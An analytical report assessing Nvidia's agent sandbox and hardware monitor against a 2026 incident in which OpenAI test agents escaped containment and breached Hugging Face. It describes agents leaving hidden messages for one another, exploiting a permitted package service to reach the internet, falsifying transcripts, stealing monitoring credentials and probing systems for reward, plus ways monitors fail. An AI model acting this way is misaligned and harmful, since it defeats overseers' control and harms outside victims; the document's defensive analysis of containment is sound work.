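A monitor on separate hardware is useful only if that hardware runs the right software. Attestation lets another computer check this remotely. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a fingerprint of the next one before running it, and the chip stores these fingerprints. The other computer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The other computer then verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those it expects. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer recorded while the machine still ran the right software.

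Nvidia describes the environment on BlueField as attestable and Sentry's records as attested, so a security team could confirm that a record came from a genuine BlueField running the expected software. HotHardware quotes "tamper-proof telemetry", but Nvidia's October post uses the weaker and more accurate "tamper-evident", which means that records can still be changed or deleted, but a reader can detect it. Attestation also doesn't show that the record is complete, because traffic that avoided the DPU leaves no trace in it. The proof depends on Nvidia's keys, so anyone relying on it has to trust Nvidia.

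A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that encrypts a program's memory and prevents even the server's operating system from reading it. A hospital might use one to analyse patient records on a rented machine, after an attestation has shown that the right program is inside. A TEE protects a program from its host, which is the reverse of what an agent sandbox does. The two can be combined, but not always with Argus, because a TEE normally prevents other devices, including a DPU, from reading its memory. An operator who put an agent in a TEE would probably lose most of the ability to monitor what the agent was running through Argus.

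Researchers have broken these protections repeatedly. Some attacks used only software to infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and chip makers released updates to counter many of them. In 2025 several academic teams placed cheap devices between a server's processor and its memory chips. Some teams extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems, which let them forge attestations. Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products resist an attacker with this kind of physical access.

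That reply is reasonable where the agent is the only threat, since an agent can't open a server and solder a device to it. It is weaker when the company that owns the machine has something to hide. If an AI developer used attestation to convince a regulator that it had monitored its agents, the regulator would have to consider who had access to the building.

Agents pose a more direct risk through software flaws in Sentry itself. A bug in the code Tower uses to read an agent's text could let the agent attack the monitor. The judging models could also follow instructions hidden in a request. The DPU gives an agent fewer ways to reach its monitor, but the monitor must still read what the agent writes.

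### Which functions need Nvidia's hardware

Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* confirms that Sentry requires supported hardware, and HotHardware reported in September that Sentry was available only on Nvidia's own servers. The table separates Sentry from the functions it performs because other companies sell hardware or services for most of them.

| Function | Does it need Nvidia hardware today? | Nearest equivalents |
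|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the monitor from the server | Yes for Sentry, which needs BlueField-4 | AMD's Pensando DPUs, Intel's infrastructure processing units, Amazon's Nitro cards and Google's Titanium system; several such chips use processor cores designed by Arm |
| Traffic inspection | Yes for Sentry, but not for the function | Envoy on an ordinary server; Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor, which screen prompts and answers |
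| Attestation | Yes for Sentry's records, but not for the function | AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX, Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Google's Confidential VMs |
| Quarantine | Yes for Sentry, but not for the function | Firewall rules on AMD's DPUs or in Amazon's and Google's clouds, triggered by the operator's own monitoring |

Amazon and Google use their equivalents of Nvidia's BlueField card to run their own clouds, and customers can't install monitors on them. AMD's and Intel's cards are closer to BlueField because buyers can program them, but they would have to write or find software that understands agents. Nvidia's current advantage is that it has assembled the pieces into one design. A company with a good security team could build something similar from other vendors' parts, though probably without the memory inspection.

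Even the memory inspection doesn't require Nvidia's newest servers. In January 2026, Nvidia published a guide for running Argus on the older BlueField-3, and Argus can inspect servers with Arm processors or x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. A company could therefore use Argus on an Intel server, but it would still need to add an Nvidia DPU such as the BlueField-3, and it wouldn't have the rest of Sentry.

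### OpenShell on ordinary processors

OpenShell already runs on ordinary x86 and Arm machines. Nvidia's *Support Matrix* (2026) lists Linux on both types as supported, along with Apple's Arm-based Macs. It lists Windows on x86 as experimental, while another page of Nvidia's documentation includes a way to run OpenShell directly on Windows with either type of processor. Nvidia's September press release is misleading because it describes OpenShell as running on Vera and says the software "can be extended" to processors from Arm and Intel, as if that work still had to be done.

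Nvidia (2026) had already named x86 and Arm versions of Linux on a page last updated on 18 March, two days after OpenShell's launch, so this wasn't new in September. AMD's processors should work too, since they run the same x86 programs as Intel's, although the press release doesn't mention AMD.

"Extended" may mean something narrower, such as tuning OpenShell for a particular chip or including that chip in the tested reference design. Nvidia claims OpenShell slows agents very little on Vera, but the release includes no comparison with an Intel, AMD or other Arm processor.

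## Would these controls have stopped the 2026 incidents?

*Nvidia releases AI safety software* (Nellis, 2026) quotes Justin Boitano of Nvidia as saying that the Platform "could have stopped the breach if it was being used in frontier labs" early on to test models. The published reports support that claim, provided OpenAI had used much stricter settings than it did in July. OpenAI could have adopted most of those settings without Nvidia's products, but it couldn't have used the whole Platform, because Nvidia launched Sentry only in September and still called OpenShell alpha software in mid-year.

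The breach at Hugging Face combined several kinds of failure, and each control suits some of them better than others.

| What failed | Sandbox such as OpenShell | Monitor on separate hardware | Shared incident reports | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that were missing or too loose | Yes, with strict rules | Partly, as a second set of limits | Little help | Fairly high |
| A flaw in the isolation | Partly, because the agents went through a permitted service | Perhaps, by cutting agents off from their model | Little help against unknown flaws | Low |
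| Alerts that didn't stop the test | No | Yes, if it acted without waiting for staff | Perhaps, through a second opinion | Moderate |
| Weaknesses at Hugging Face and other services | Only by keeping the agents away | Little help | Yes, if the warning came early enough | Moderate |

### Loose limits

According to OpenAI, the agents that began leaving notes for one another in May didn't need to exploit a flaw, because they all had the same login to the internal package service. OpenShell could have prevented the notes with a rule that let agents download packages but not write to the service. The rule would have had to be in enforce mode, not the default audit mode.

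OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work in early July, but the agents soon found another way to leave messages. METR and Redwood Research explain that the agents needed only the permissions for installing packages, and that the service wasn't designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI's timeline records the first of these messages as a write request, so a read-only rule would probably have blocked it too. The agents might then have looked for a less obvious channel, such as the addresses of the pages they requested.

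Nvidia's design pays more attention to cooperation between an agent and the sub-agents it creates. Ali Golshan, who directs AI software at Nvidia, told Nellis that the tools use mathematical formulas to detect workarounds, such as creating sub-agents to get past a block. Under OpenShell, a sub-agent can't have wider permissions than the limit set for it. But the agents in July were separate runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. Each could have stayed within its own permissions and still helped the others through the shared service. Checking each agent's policy separately would probably miss this, so the operator also has to check what agents can do to one another through each service they share.

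### A flaw in a permitted service

On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. This supports Nvidia's argument for putting controls where an agent can't reach them. But the agent then reached the internet through a flaw in the package service, which had its own connection.

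OpenShell checks where a request is going, and the package service would have been on the list of permitted destinations. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* describes this as a common gap, in which an allowed service can cause effects outside the intended controls. An operator could have narrowed the rule to the few requests that an installer normally makes, which would have blocked many other functions without anyone having to know which were flawed. That rule might still have been too loose, because on 13 July agents exploited another flaw in how the service handled one type of package, so even some ordinary-looking package requests weren't safe.

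Repairing known flaws wasn't enough either. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July and reported the first flaw to its developer, JFrog. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

Removing the service would have been safer. OpenAI did this after the breach, when it also required small virtual machines for all such work and at first blocked every outgoing connection. For tests of models without their usual safeguards, NVIDIA similarly advises denying all communication by default, using the strongest isolation and quarantining agents automatically. If these limits had been in place on 7 July, the agents would not have had the route they used. Tasks that needed extra packages would have been harder to run, though OpenAI could have installed many of those packages before each test began.

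But strict network limits are hard to maintain. In late August OpenAI published a plan for several independent layers of network control. A month later it paused tool use by its most capable models, including in training, while it closed gaps in its network restrictions, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*. The plan was probably only partly in place by then, but the pause is a reason to doubt that one more sandbox would have been enough to stop the incidents.

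The package service's servers needed protection as well as the agents' hosts. On 19 July, agents broke out of one of the service's containers by exploiting a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. Running the service in a small virtual machine would have added a barrier. Using OpenShell only for the agents would have added no protection to the service's servers.

### Alerts that didn't stop the test

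OpenAI's staff had enough evidence to stop the tests before the attack on Hugging Face. After the alert of 27 June, they worked out that agents were exchanging messages through the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. On 5 July they found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the incident-response leaders didn't yet grasp the significance of the messages between agents.

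IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) rightly emphasizes incident response for these two dates. Better sensors would have given the staff little new information. The best argument for Sentry in this case is that a monitor that cut agents off automatically would not have depended on the staff's judgement.

The agents were assigned to hack, so a monitor that stopped everything resembling an attack would also have ended the legitimate part of the test. OpenAI says its commercial safeguards would have flagged the answers ExploitGym requires, and it would presumably have switched off such a monitor along with its other safeguards. A simpler and more suitable rule would have been to stop any agent that contacted a machine other than its assigned target or the few services it needed. An ordinary firewall can enforce most of that rule,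 although it would have to treat the package service with special care.

Some evidence suggests that reading the agents' reasoning would have helped. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the July runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI produced both results after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't say how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. The results make Nvidia's idea of judging an agent's requests more plausible but don't measure how well Sentry judges them.

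OpenAI's new procedure might have changed the outcome more than any of these controls. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, staff had already confirmed that the activity was real.

Separate hardware would also have given investigators a more trustworthy record. METR and Redwood evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. The two statements may concern different records, and a copy that the agents couldn't alter would make such questions easier to settle.

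But the hardware doesn't protect a monitor whose passwords are kept elsewhere. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from an OpenAI password store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. Sentry would be exposed to the same kind of theft if a company kept the passwords for its BlueField processors in a similar store.

### Weaknesses at Hugging Face and elsewhere

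A sandbox at OpenAI couldn't have fixed the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Agents found 14 working user logins in a public dataset there, as well as flaws in the software that processes datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of the production system to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. Tighter separation between parts of the production system would have slowed the agents, as it would any human intruder.

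Hugging Face, the victim, would have had difficulty using Sentry because much of the affected system ran in public clouds, where the cloud provider would have had to offer the monitor.

Shared reports could have helped more. On 26 May, during unrelated research, OpenAI's agents found six publicly exposed Hugging Face logins and tried to use them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July breach, but a prompt warning would still have given Hugging Face more than six weeks to find and cancel exposed logins before agents found the 14 in July. Someone at OpenAI would have had to notice the attempt first. An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access at about that time, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the team knew about the logins.

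### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Entrepreneur's *Worried About AI Agents Destroying the World?* reports that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also escaped their test environments. Anthropic disclosed its cases at the end of July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

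A misconfigured test is the kind of failure that a sandbox handles best. If a sandbox blocks every connection unless a rule allows it, an engineer who forgets a rule leaves the agent with too little access, which soon becomes obvious. In a sandbox that is open by default, the same mistake can go unnoticed until someone outside complains. If the agent published its package through an ordinary connection to a public index, a read-only rule would have blocked the upload.

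A strict default doesn't help when an engineer writes the wrong rule. OpenShell's policy prover could catch some of these errors if the operator's maximum policy forbade all internet access, but it wouldn't detect a network route that the policy doesn't describe. Any lab can also write a short, harmless program that tries to reach an outside address before each test and cancels the test if it connects.

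If misconfiguration also explains the Meta and Google cases, the same reasoning applies to them. Entrepreneur doesn't describe what went wrong there, so I'm less confident about them than about the other cases. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, was involved in both the Meta and Google incidents. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has also had incidents involving Irregular, which OpenAI says were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

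When an outside firm runs a test, the developer's own sandbox may not protect anyone, because the agents work in the tester's environment. Adoption by a few testing firms could therefore matter more than adoption by many ordinary users. The Free Press Journal's partial list of the Platform's partners doesn't include Irregular. If Irregular is an unlisted partner, its evaluations would be a good place to try the Platform on capable models, but someone else should check the results.

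Sandboxes are less effective in other cases. NVIDIA mentions a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that agents took unapproved actions involving people and infrastructure. If an agent is allowed to send email, a network rule can limit who receives it but is poorly suited to judging whether the message deceives them.

### How often do sandboxes hold?

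Nobody appears to have published an independent test of OpenShell or Sentry. The claims about July come from Nvidia, and neither Nellis nor The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* reports a demonstration. In its advice on agent security, Nvidia itself says vendors should state which paths a control covers, what it assumes and what it leaves out. Boitano names one assumption, early use in the labs, but doesn't specify the settings or whether the package service would have been available to the agents.

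The July breach gives a rough measure of how well OpenAI's old sandbox contained its agents. METR and Redwood report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July. If that means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of them joined the message board and at most 3.5% took part in the attack. By that measure, the sandbox kept well over 90% of agents out of the attack, but the breach was still major.

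A percentage of this kind is misleading for large tests. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out by itself. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. In July a single discovery was also enough to help hundreds of other agents, because they could read about it on the message board. A useful test of OpenShell would therefore run many agents together and count how often any of them gets out.

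A vendor that tested its sandbox with short, solvable tasks would also probably overestimate its security, because the agents would have little reason to look for a way out. Tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part in the discussions.

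The clearest published effect so far comes from a softer control, the instructions and harness a model runs with. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness of OpenAI's commercial products. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI designed the test itself. If the number of attackers in July had fallen by the same factor, about seven of the 700 would have remained, so the operator would still have needed a sandbox, though it would have had far fewer attacks to contain.

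OpenAI's repairs also lack independent confirmation. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover its plans for fixing the problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to assess whether a developer's planned measures would reliably address the causes. METR thinks such a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

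### Containment and an agent's aims

The Free Press Journal accepts the engineering case for the Platform but objects that "containment is not alignment". Alignment means that a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend, and a sandbox doesn't improve a model's aims. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the Hugging Face breach a containment failure, but CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

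OpenAI's evidence supports the broader diagnosis. Its report describes training runs that rewarded agents for getting the right result by probing systems they weren't supposed to use. In one run that contributed to the main model in the breach, this probing became more common as training went on. If a company confines such a model without fixing the cause, the model will keep testing its limits, and a more capable successor may find gaps it missed.

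Nvidia replies that the limits should hold regardless of the agent's aims. It tells operators to treat the model, its harness and its tools as untrusted, since any of them may be mistaken, compromised or hostile. This argument is strong because engineers can check whether a connection is closed, while nobody can yet reliably verify a model's aims. Nvidia also concedes that enforcement "is not infallible" and that a policy can be wrong. Its reply therefore justifies using a sandbox with every model, even one that seems well behaved, but it doesn't justify giving more dangerous work to a model with known bad habits.

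Containment can also affect what a model learns. The agents that set up the July message board came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while earlier agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet through the package service. If a sandbox had blocked those shortcuts during training, they would have earned no reward, and the model might have been less likely to look for them later. Boitano spoke of using the Platform when labs evaluate their models, but for this model the July evaluation was too late to prevent the habit, and a tighter sandbox would have helped more in May.

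## How does reliance on one vendor's hardware affect participation and independence?

Nvidia gives OpenShell away, but Sentry, the monitor on separate hardware, runs only on Nvidia's processors. Other chip makers may therefore hesitate to promote the Platform, and customers who build on it may find it harder to change suppliers.

### Do chip rivals stay away?

AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI and Meta were missing from the Platform's partner list in September 2026. HotHardware attributes their absence to competition with Nvidia in AI chips. AMD and Intel sell processors to anyone, and the other three design their own. But competition in chips alone does not seem to keep companies away, since Microsoft also designs AI chips and is both a Platform partner and an Alliance member. Amazon, which designs AI chips too, and Intel have joined the Alliance.

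The Platform's list also changed quickly. About three weeks later Nvidia announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture and named Google Cloud, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business among the companies working with it. That wording is loose, but a company determined not to promote a rival's hardware would probably have objected to being named. Of HotHardware's five companies, only AMD is absent from the Alliance's list and both of Nvidia's announcements.

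The explanation is more plausible if it covers only companies that sell server processors to the same customers as Nvidia. Google, Amazon and Microsoft use their own chips largely in their own clouds, where they also rent out Nvidia's, so they benefit if agents run safely on either. AMD and Intel sell x86 processors that compete directly with Nvidia's Vera, and neither could comfortably endorse Nvidia's October release, which claims that Vera delivers twice the performance of x86 processors.

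Financiarul reports that Intel and Arm support Nvidia's effort because other companies can adapt OpenShell to their chips. It makes sense for them to support the free software, and doing so doesn't require them to recommend Nvidia's BlueField hardware. Competition may well explain AMD's absence, but AMD hasn't confirmed this.

### Customers and investments

Many of the Platform's supporters already do business with Nvidia. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro sell servers with Nvidia's chips. Red Hat sells OpenShift, software for running applications in containers. Express Computer's *Red Hat announces support for Red Hat OpenShift on NVIDIA BlueField DPUs* describes how OpenShift works with BlueField. Red Hat can therefore sell OpenShift to BlueField owners, although the software also runs on other hardware.

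Another reason for companies that sell agents to take part is that their customers own Nvidia equipment. Paul Smith, Anthropic's commercial chief, explains the integration in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With Microsoft, Anthropic, Palantir On Board* by saying that companies need to direct and verify what agents do in sensitive environments. Anthropic can meet that demand without taking a position on Nvidia's role in the market. This probably also explains why Nvidia listed Google, Meta and OpenAI in October as developers whose agents customers can run.

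Some companies may fear losing access to scarce chips. The US Department of Justice has asked whether Nvidia put pressure on its customers, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials have also explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers that bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors. Nvidia declined to comment, and an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The report doesn't connect these questions to the Platform or the Alliance.

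But a supplier can influence its customers without threatening them. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia acknowledged allocating chips to the customers it thinks will use them soonest. A server maker waiting for its share has reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia even if nobody asks it for a favour. This is another reason not to read much into a server maker's name on a partner list.

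Nvidia's investments don't explain much about which companies joined. Reuters reports that Nvidia backs both Anthropic and OpenAI, but doesn't give the size of either stake. Anthropic accepted a place on the Platform's list, but OpenAI is not on it. OhmyNews relays the theory that OpenAI stayed off to show independence from a major investor, though Anthropic has the same investor. Intel, in which Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in September 2025, joined the Alliance but is not on the Platform's list.

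Nvidia's investments in other companies affect how much weight those companies' endorsements deserve. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* reports that Nvidia has invested its growing cash reserves in cloud providers, suppliers and research laboratories. CoreWeave, a cloud company in which Nvidia holds shares, is preparing infrastructure for OpenShell. Jolyen's *Jensen Huang’s Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia’s Open AI Strategy* identifies Reflection AI, whose agents can run on OpenShell, as another Nvidia investment. These companies may have sound technical reasons for supporting OpenShell, but a buyer who wants an outside opinion would need one from a company that Nvidia doesn't partly own.

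### From free software to a hardware purchase

Dependence on Nvidia would probably grow gradually. A company can start with OpenShell on the servers it already has, at no cost. Its staff then write policies in OpenShell's format and connect other products to OpenShell. Nvidia lists 11 security suppliers, including Fortinet, Okta and Zscaler, that are adding support for the Reference Architecture. Each connection makes OpenShell more useful, but also makes it harder to switch to another sandbox.

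Later the company's auditors may ask for a monitor that an escaped agent can't reach. Sentry is the obvious candidate because Nvidia designed it to work with OpenShell. Financiarul reports that Nvidia presents the whole Platform as a simple software update for companies that already run recent Nvidia hardware. Companies without that hardware have to buy equipment first.

Other companies' products can reinforce this reliance. Nvidia says ServiceNow's AI Passport lets a business revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026). A business that relies on revoking access in hardware needs BlueField as well as ServiceNow.

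A rival such as AMD then has two unattractive options. The licence allows it to write an OpenShell-compatible monitor for its own network processors, but this would make software that started at Nvidia more valuable. Nvidia could also design new features of OpenShell and Sentry together, leaving AMD to catch up after each release. AMD could instead support a different sandbox, but it would have to ask customers to rewrite their policies. Comparable hardware already exists, so AMD's main problem would be persuading enough software makers to support it.

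A public interface between the sandbox and the monitor would make this much easier. It would define how OpenShell passes its policy to a monitor, and how the monitor reports violations and orders quarantines. Nvidia, AMD and Intel could then compete on the speed and accuracy of their monitors. OpenShell's maintainers could publish their half of the interface, but Nvidia would have to make Sentry follow it. Nvidia did not mention any such plan in its October release.

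The release promotes a complete set of Nvidia products. In it, Jensen Huang says that "agents can think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". In December Nvidia added its Groq 3 LPX hardware, and it claims that security companies have run their safety models on it up to 20 times faster than on existing systems. Networking equipment and Groq processors are the two product lines in the Justice Department's questions about chip allocations. Selling them for agent safety gives customers a new reason to buy products that regulators were already asking about, though it isn't improper and the combination may be good engineering.

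Reliance on a single supplier also creates a security risk. In the Alliance's founding statement, Nvidia wants defenders to build across "a multi-vendor ecosystem and avoid single points of failure". Its argument is about AI models, but it applies equally to monitors. If every company used Sentry, an agent that found a flaw in it could exploit that flaw at all of them.

### A company with 100 servers

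Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents on 100 servers, 20 on each. Forty of the servers have a BlueField-4 and the other 60 have ordinary network cards. The company installs OpenShell on all 100 and Sentry wherever it can.

| Protection | 40 servers with BlueField-4 | 60 servers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on files, programs and connections | Yes, through OpenShell | Yes, through OpenShell |
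| A monitor that still runs if an agent takes over the server | Yes, through Sentry | No, unless the company builds one elsewhere on its network |
| Inspection of the server's memory from outside | Yes | No |
| Quarantine from separate hardware | Yes | Only through other equipment, such as a firewall |
| Signed record of the agent's traffic | Yes | No |

Forty is the most favourable count. If the company bought its cards for faster storage and sends model traffic through a different card, Sentry would miss that traffic until somebody changed the network. The company should check which card carries its model traffic before relying on any "yes" in the table's middle column.

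Partial cover also protects less than 40% suggests, because one unmonitored escape can be enough. Suppose agents escape on five different servers chosen at random. The chance that Sentry covers all five is

(40/100) × (39/99) × (38/98) × (37/97) × (36/96) ≈ 0.009

or a little under 1%. An agent that took over one of the 60 other servers could also attack the rest of the company's network from there.

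The company can improve these odds by choosing where its agents run. If 600 of the 2,000 agents handle customer records or run code they have written, all 600 can run on the 40 monitored servers, which have room for 800. The remaining agents would run under OpenShell alone, with narrower permissions. This costs almost nothing and would be a sensible first step even for a company that planned to buy more hardware.

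Full coverage with Sentry would require 60 more BlueField-4 cards, installed in compatible servers that Nvidia supports. The company would have to replace any servers that don't qualify. Nvidia claims that Sentry on BlueField-4 increases agent capacity by up to 20%, presumably because the card takes over work from the main processor. A 20% gain on all 60 machines would equal the capacity of 12 extra servers and offset part of the cost. Nvidia doesn't give the test conditions, so the company should measure the gain on one machine first.

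The cheaper option is to send the model traffic from the 60 servers through a separate, locked-down machine. This is probably enough for many companies, even without memory inspection, especially if their riskiest agents already run on monitored servers.

If the company later moved to AMD equipment, it could keep OpenShell and most of its policies. It would lose Sentry and have to replace the signed records and the connection to products such as AI Passport. The move would therefore be easiest for a company that had made sure from the start that its agents were reasonably safe without Sentry.

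### Five tests of independence

The Alliance, OpenShell and Sentry depend on Nvidia to very different degrees.

| Test | The Alliance | OpenShell | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | Five firms led the SAFE draft; members write their own tools | Nvidia's staff and outsiders, in unknown proportions | Nvidia |
| Who pays? | Mostly the members whose staff do the work | Mostly the contributors' employers | Nvidia, which can recover the cost through hardware sales |
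| Who sets the rules? | Unclear, though the Linux Foundation is host | Its maintainers, under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's policies | Nvidia |
| Who profits? | Sellers of open tools and of the chips that run open models | Firms that build products on it, including Nvidia | Nvidia and the makers of servers with BlueField |
| Who can leave? | Any member, at little cost | Any user willing to rewrite its policies | Users who can replace the monitor and perhaps the hardware |

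By these tests, Sentry is an ordinary commercial product, which is fine as long as nobody mistakes it for a shared one. OpenShell is much more independent than it was in the summer. The Alliance is harder to judge because Nvidia gains from both its message and its software.

Bluewin's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Form AI Security Alliance* notes that a more diverse and open AI industry could increase demand for Nvidia's hardware. Jolyen adds that open models bring Nvidia new customers while Google and OpenAI develop their own processors. As part of this strategy, Nvidia agreed to pay the coding start-up Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and it develops a family of open models called Nemotron.

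According to Bluewin, companies that sell closed models also have something to gain, because limits on open models could strengthen their position. However, two of them, Google and OpenAI, signed the letter supporting open weights.

Open models also run on AMD's chips, so Nvidia doesn't get all the benefit. A company that earns money from open models has more reason to keep paying for them than one that supports them out of generosity. The risk is that Nvidia's priorities change. After Huang resigned in November, the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and according to Jolyen she hadn't publicly said where she stood on the company's investments in open models. An Nvidia employee told TechCrunch that work on Nemotron should continue undisturbed.

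### The Hugging Face purchase

Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. The two companies remain separate while the sale awaits regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that roughly $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia.

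The Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Millions of developers get models and datasets from Hugging Face. If the site recommended models tuned for Nvidia's chips, or tested new files on Nvidia's hardware first, rivals could lose customers even if they could still use the site. Huang pledged that the platform would stay open to other companies' models, clouds and processors, and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. That pledge rules out blocking rivals outright, but not favouring Nvidia in search results or technical support.

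In an earlier case, Nvidia bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers, in December 2025. Some AI specialists worried about their future access to the software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open and supported. The Justice Department has also looked at that purchase. How Nvidia treats SchedMD's users on rival hardware over the next few years would be better evidence than either promise.

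The purchase matters to the Alliance mainly because of SAFE. Five firms led the drafting of SAFE, including Nvidia, and Nvidia will own one of the other four once the sale is complete. The remaining three, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat, do business with Nvidia.

None of this shows that the draft favours Nvidia, whose own agents would be subject to the same reporting duties. But if an agent built by one of Nvidia's competitors broke into Hugging Face in 2028, the competitor would have to notify a company that Nvidia owns and send SAFE a report on how its own systems had failed. The competitor would want to know that nobody at Nvidia could read that report for commercial purposes. SAFE could address this concern by hiring analysts who work for no member and by barring members from reading reports about their competitors.

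The sale also affects how to read Hugging Face's praise for the Platform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already agreed to sell the company to the Platform's maker when he wrote that if OpenAI had run the Platform on the agents that attacked his company, it would have caught them before Hugging Face did. He added that readers should treat this with reservations and that it needed far more transparency.

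Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Delangue promised to keep fighting for open-source AI after Huang's resignation. If the sale goes through, he will need Nvidia's new leadership to agree.

### The case for letting Nvidia go first

Nvidia's best defence is that somebody has to build the first version. A committee of competing chip makers might have spent two years agreeing on an interface while agents kept escaping. Nvidia had a suitable processor, engineers who knew it and money to spend, so it naturally wrote Sentry for BlueField. A monitor on separate hardware has to be built for a particular design, and it is reasonable to make it work on one before attempting five. The Free Press Journal notes that Sentry depends on Nvidia's silicon "for now", which leaves open versions for other chips.

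Nvidia can also point out that it has given up control where it could. Anyone may copy OpenShell and develop a separate version, and the Linux Foundation hosts the Alliance and, through its cloud-computing arm, OpenShell. The Alliance also didn't start entirely from Nvidia's work. Vaughan-Nichols notes that at launch it was building on two Linux Foundation projects, Akrites and the Open Source Security Foundation.

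This defence is convincing for the Alliance and OpenShell but much less so for Sentry, which Nvidia still controls alone. Being first is a good reason for a lead only if the lead is temporary. The defence would be stronger if Nvidia announced when and how other manufacturers could connect their own monitors.

### What became of earlier fears

The closest precedent for Sentry is probably the Trusted Computing Group. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft started its predecessor in 1999, and AMD helped found the group itself in 2003. The group designed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores secret keys and records which software a computer starts. BlueField's attestation uses the same basic idea.

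Critics feared that the chip would take control of personal computers away from their owners. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, called trusted computing "treacherous computing". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that software companies could use it to lock customers in, for instance by making documents unreadable in a competitor's program.

Most of this didn't happen on ordinary PCs. The TPM is mainly used to protect passwords and disk encryption keys. Linux supports it, and PC owners can still install software that no vendor has approved. The group's specification became an international standard in 2009. Several competing manufacturers sell the chips, and Intel and AMD build the function into their processors.

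The critics were partly right, though. In 2021 Microsoft required a recent TPM for Windows 11, so many older computers that still worked well couldn't officially run it. The security feature had been optional for about two decades and became compulsory once most new machines included it. A similar change could happen to agent monitors if insurers or regulators began to require separate hardware, and it would cost much more if only one company sold that hardware.

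Nvidia's CUDA is the less reassuring precedent. This programming software has been free since 2007, but it officially supports only Nvidia's graphics processors. Developers wrote so much code for it that rivals have struggled to win them over, even though AMD has offered tools for converting CUDA programs since 2016. According to Kirkwood, France's competition authority was still worried in 2024 about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA.

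OpenShell is more like the TPM than CUDA because anyone can adapt it and it already runs on competing processors, while Sentry is currently more like CUDA. Rival manufacturers could build TPMs because the group published a specification and let them follow it. If Nvidia did the same for the connection between OpenShell and Sentry, the company with 100 servers could put AMD or Intel cards in its other 60 machines and keep a single set of policies.
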